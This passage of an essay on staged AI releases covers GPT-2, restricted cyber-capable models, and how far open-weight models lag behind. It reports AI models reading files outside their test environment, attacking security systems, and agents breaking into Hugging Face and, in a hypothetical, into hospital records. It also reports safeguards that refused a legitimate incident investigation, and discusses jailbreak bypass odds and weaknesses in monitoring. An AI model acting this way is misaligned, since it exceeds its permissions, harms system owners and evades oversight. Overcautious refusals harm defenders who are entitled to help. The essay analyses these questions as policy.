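By the time OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, there was little left to withhold. OpenAI had said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. That same month, an outside team released its own model of the same size as the full version, at a computing cost of about $50,000 according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released even larger models since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example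 of a complete staged release.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found people on public forums discussing how to misuse the model, but no sign that they had the skill or the plans to do it. The researchers thought press coverage of the first announcement had prompted the discussion, which suggests that withholding the model created a small attention hazard.

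Finding no misuse doesn't show that the staged release prevented any. Criminals could have used the outside team's model from August, and nobody caught any doing so, which suggests that GPT-2 wasn't much use to them. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know about every threat, and a competent propagandist wouldn't have discussed his plans on a public forum.

### Learning by use and getting a head start

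OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems. It argues that developers should do this because people and institutions adapt to AI only by encountering real systems. A school, for example, can't write a sensible rule about chatbots and homework before any pupil has used one. Developers also can't foresee every misuse in a laboratory. If that is right, waiting until society is ready for AI before releasing any would be self-defeating, just as Kant argued that people can't become ready for freedom without first being free.

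The other argument for going slowly is that defenders need a head start. If a new model can find flaws in software, the people who maintain the software should have it before attackers do. This conflicts with iterative deployment, which gives everybody early access, because a head start requires some people to wait. A company can partly combine the two approaches by releasing a weaker or more restricted version to the public and the full version to defenders.

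OpenAI's argument resembles Godwin's claim that each discovery prepares people for the next. It is most convincing when applied to people's judgement, because someone who has caught one chatbot inventing a court case will probably check what the next one tells him.

But Godwin was describing arguments, and following one argument makes a reader better able to follow another. A year of using chatbots doesn't make a hospital's old computers more secure, because people still have to write and install the patches. Attackers also practise on each model as it comes out, so gradual release prepares them as well.

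Godwin also thought that truths would arrive in a workable order without anyone planning it. An AI company decides what the public gets and when, and it often has a stronger model that it has not released. This is much closer to the "piecemeal communication" he objected to, although his charge of imposture does not apply to a company that says openly what it is holding back. The public does not set the pace either, because a company with competitors may release the next model before anybody has adjusted to the last.

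### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

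The software developer Willison (2026) summarized Anthropic's reason as giving the software industry time to prepare. This is a weak readiness condition because it doesn't specify what the industry has to finish or how anyone would know it had. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release.

By early June, access had widened to roughly 200 partner organizations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and less capable model. A version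 with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

The software industry hadn't finished preparing by then. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched few of the open-source flaws it had reported. Anthropic had instead built a filter it trusted. A filter is a countermeasure, and if it works, the public can have the model before all the patches are ready. But Anthropic had given a different condition in April, and it was Anthropic that decided whether either condition was met.

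Governments as well as companies can cause a hosted model to be withdrawn. Shortly after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

By September Anthropic was selling a successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety assessment, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. At launch these were a set of US organizations, according to tbreak.

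The readiness condition here is a check that each user has to pass. That is easier to apply than a condition on the whole software industry, and it lets Anthropic admit people one at a time. Anthropic was already relaxing the biology filters for vetted scientists and planned to do the same for security researchers "in the near future".

Anthropic made greater reliability a further condition for loosening the public filters, but it gave no figure for how reliable they would have to become. Because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, the company chose a wider safety margin while it improved the filters, and it accepted that they would block some harmless work until then.

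Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user, because programmers need that to fix their own work. But people can also use it on someone else's code and keep the results to themselves, so the line between the two versions doesn't simply separate defence from attack. Anthropic is relying on the difference between finding a flaw and building a working attack, which is a sensible place to draw the line only while building the attack remains hard.

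Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators contributed, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's on one risk, that the model might greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way past the filters that would allow very serious harm. It also reported that the model goes along with misuse, and accepts claims of authorization it can't verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. The safety of the vetted version therefore depends more on the vetting, since someone who steals an approved account may meet little further resistance.

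### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level for an unfinished model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

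OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in a browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

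Before releasing Astra, OpenAI required its safeguards to make the risk of severe harm small enough. They had to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks and catch Astra if it attacked something on its own initiative. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it worked on both, and on 1 September it said the safeguards were sufficient. The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying customers were to follow within days.

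The public version of OpenAI's Astra model will review code and write patches but refuses requests such as writing a demonstration attack on a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got the more advanced abilities first, and a wider programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI didn't say what would have to happen before it opened that programme.

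One of OpenAI's figures gives some idea of how strong the public restriction is. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for the company's previous model. If every attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be

1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and a request the model doesn't refuse must still pass separate filters and monitoring that can flag the account. The calculation shows only why OpenAI needs those other layers. One of them checks the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behaviour, but Campus Technology notes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

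OpenAI widened Astra's uses within weeks. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, to Astra's safety assessment (OpenAI, 2026).

In all these cases, the company that wanted to sell the model also decided that it was safe to sell. OpenAI has at least written down its threshold, so outsiders can argue about whether Astra meets it. It is much harder to argue about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A reviewer with no stake in the sale and the power to postpone it would be a better check than a long document published on the day of release.

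### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get an equally good one elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best hosted ones.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
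| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a combined hacking score | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of ability into one index. To measure how far open models lag, it took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-runs. This test is lenient toward open models. If Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

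It gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones. And leading companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so the comparison leaves them out.

AISI's figures are more relevant here because they concern only hacking. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even when it was released. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short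 tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

AISI had found that open models lagged hosted ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. But the open models it tested had only caught up with hosted models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and another hosted model made an unusually large jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon anyone will repeat that jump. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

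The later evidence is mixed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for GLM-5.3, the next version, at 6 to 7 months. The lag also depends on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, only two months after Mythos 5 came out. It scored 54% at building attacks on hardened software, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, so its lead on that task may reflect the training more than general hacking ability.

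AISI's figures suggest a period of four to seven months, which would end between early August and early November 2026 if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. The large companies in Project Glasswing were presumably fixing their own products during that time. But only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were known to be patched by 2 November, so most of them may still have been open when the period was nearly over.

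Restriction therefore seems to give defenders roughly half a year to prepare for hacking, and possibly longer after a sudden jump like the one in April. That is enough time to patch a browser but not to replace the computers in a hospital. Withholding a model for longer wouldn't help much once a comparable one is free to download, unless withholding it slows rival developers. It might slow them, because developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Fable 5 treats requests that look like attempts to do this as high-risk.

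### The case for open weights

Z.ai also staged the release of GLM-5.3, but by delaying publication. In August 2026 it gave selected security partners access and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

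Two weeks is very little time to patch the flaws before the weights are published. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and even vendors working to Project Zero's deadline typically needed about six weeks to fix one. With a fixed date, everyone at least knew when the restriction would end, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave an end date for its strongest versions. But setting a date doesn't make the weights safer to publish if the patches aren't ready.

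Open weights have advantages for defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, suffered a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents in July 2026. Axios reports that safeguards on the leading American models blocked the company's requests for help with its investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Requests from someone analysing an attack can look much like requests from someone preparing one. A hospital could face the same refusal in the middle of a break-in, when it has no time to apply for vetted access.

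Openly released weights also allow independent scrutiny. AISI notes that some safety research requires the weights, including work by one of its own teams. When most tests take place inside the company, outsiders have to take much on trust. A developer could allow some of this scrutiny without a public release by letting selected researchers examine the weights under supervision, but the developer would then choose who scrutinizes its work.

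The objection about power is more serious. Whoever decides which organizations get the best tool for finding flaws also influences whose systems will be safest. The first partners for Mythos Preview included several of the largest technology companies, and the first users of Mythos 5.1 were American. There is good reason to start with companies whose software billions of people use, but the arrangement is still uncomfortable for their smaller competitors and for any government that doesn't want its defences to depend on a licence from the US government.

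The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes how Z.ai promoted its model as one that nobody can switch off once it has been downloaded. Customers who rely on a hosted model can lose access if the company or its government changes its mind. Z.ai profits from this argument, but June's export-control directive shows that the risk is real.

OpenAI, which competes with the developer of GLM-5.3, also has an interest in how the risks of open models are judged. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading open model, it did not gain full control of the target in any of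 41 tasks, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

By 29 October, Epoch AI was reporting that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, hadn't yet shipped them to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An attacker could run the model on his own computers, where no company could notice and ban him.

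Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right about defenders like Hugging Face, whose skilled staff could put an open model to work in the middle of an emergency, but Papadatos is right about small hospitals, which have to wait for their suppliers.

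The case for publishing weights is strongest for models well behind the best, because attackers gain less from them and defenders have had longer to prepare. It weakens as a model nears the frontier in a dangerous skill. In such a case, Z.ai should have waited for a specific event, such as the release of patches for the most serious flaws its own model had found, rather than for a fortnight. But a single capable developer can undo this restraint by publishing.

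### Secrets that protect the company

When an AI company withholds the exact wording of a jailbreak until its filter can stop it, it protects the public from people who would use it. The company can easily give the same reason for keeping quiet about an embarrassing failure, even though that secrecy mainly protects the company.

Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing breaks into a hospital's appointment system and reads patients' records. The company finds out but waits a month to tell the hospital, which can't repair its system or warn its patients in the meantime. The company could defend the delay by saying that the details were dangerous. Some of them would be, because another attacker could get in the same way. That risk justifies keeping the method from the public, but not from the hospital, which already has the weakness and is the only one able to fix it.

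An AI company whose agent has broken into a computer system may need a day or two to confirm what happened, since a false alarm could make a hospital shut down a system it needs. It can still give a provisional warning during that time. A simple test of whether secrecy is responsible or irresponsible is whether the company told the people who could reduce the harm. Someone who responsibly keeps a software flaw from the public tells the vendor on the first day. The AI company has even less excuse for waiting, because it caused the problem.

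Companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic reported that during outside testing Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't meant to reach. OpenAI published a test in which its previous model, with safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases. That admission was less damaging than it looks, because Astra, the model OpenAI was about to sell, made no such attempts.

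Announcing a danger can also be good for business, and critics who called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt suspected this motive. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also advertising the model's ability. The claim may be true, as the software flaws found by Mythos Preview suggest. But a company that is open about how powerful its model is may still be slow to admit harm the model has caused to others.
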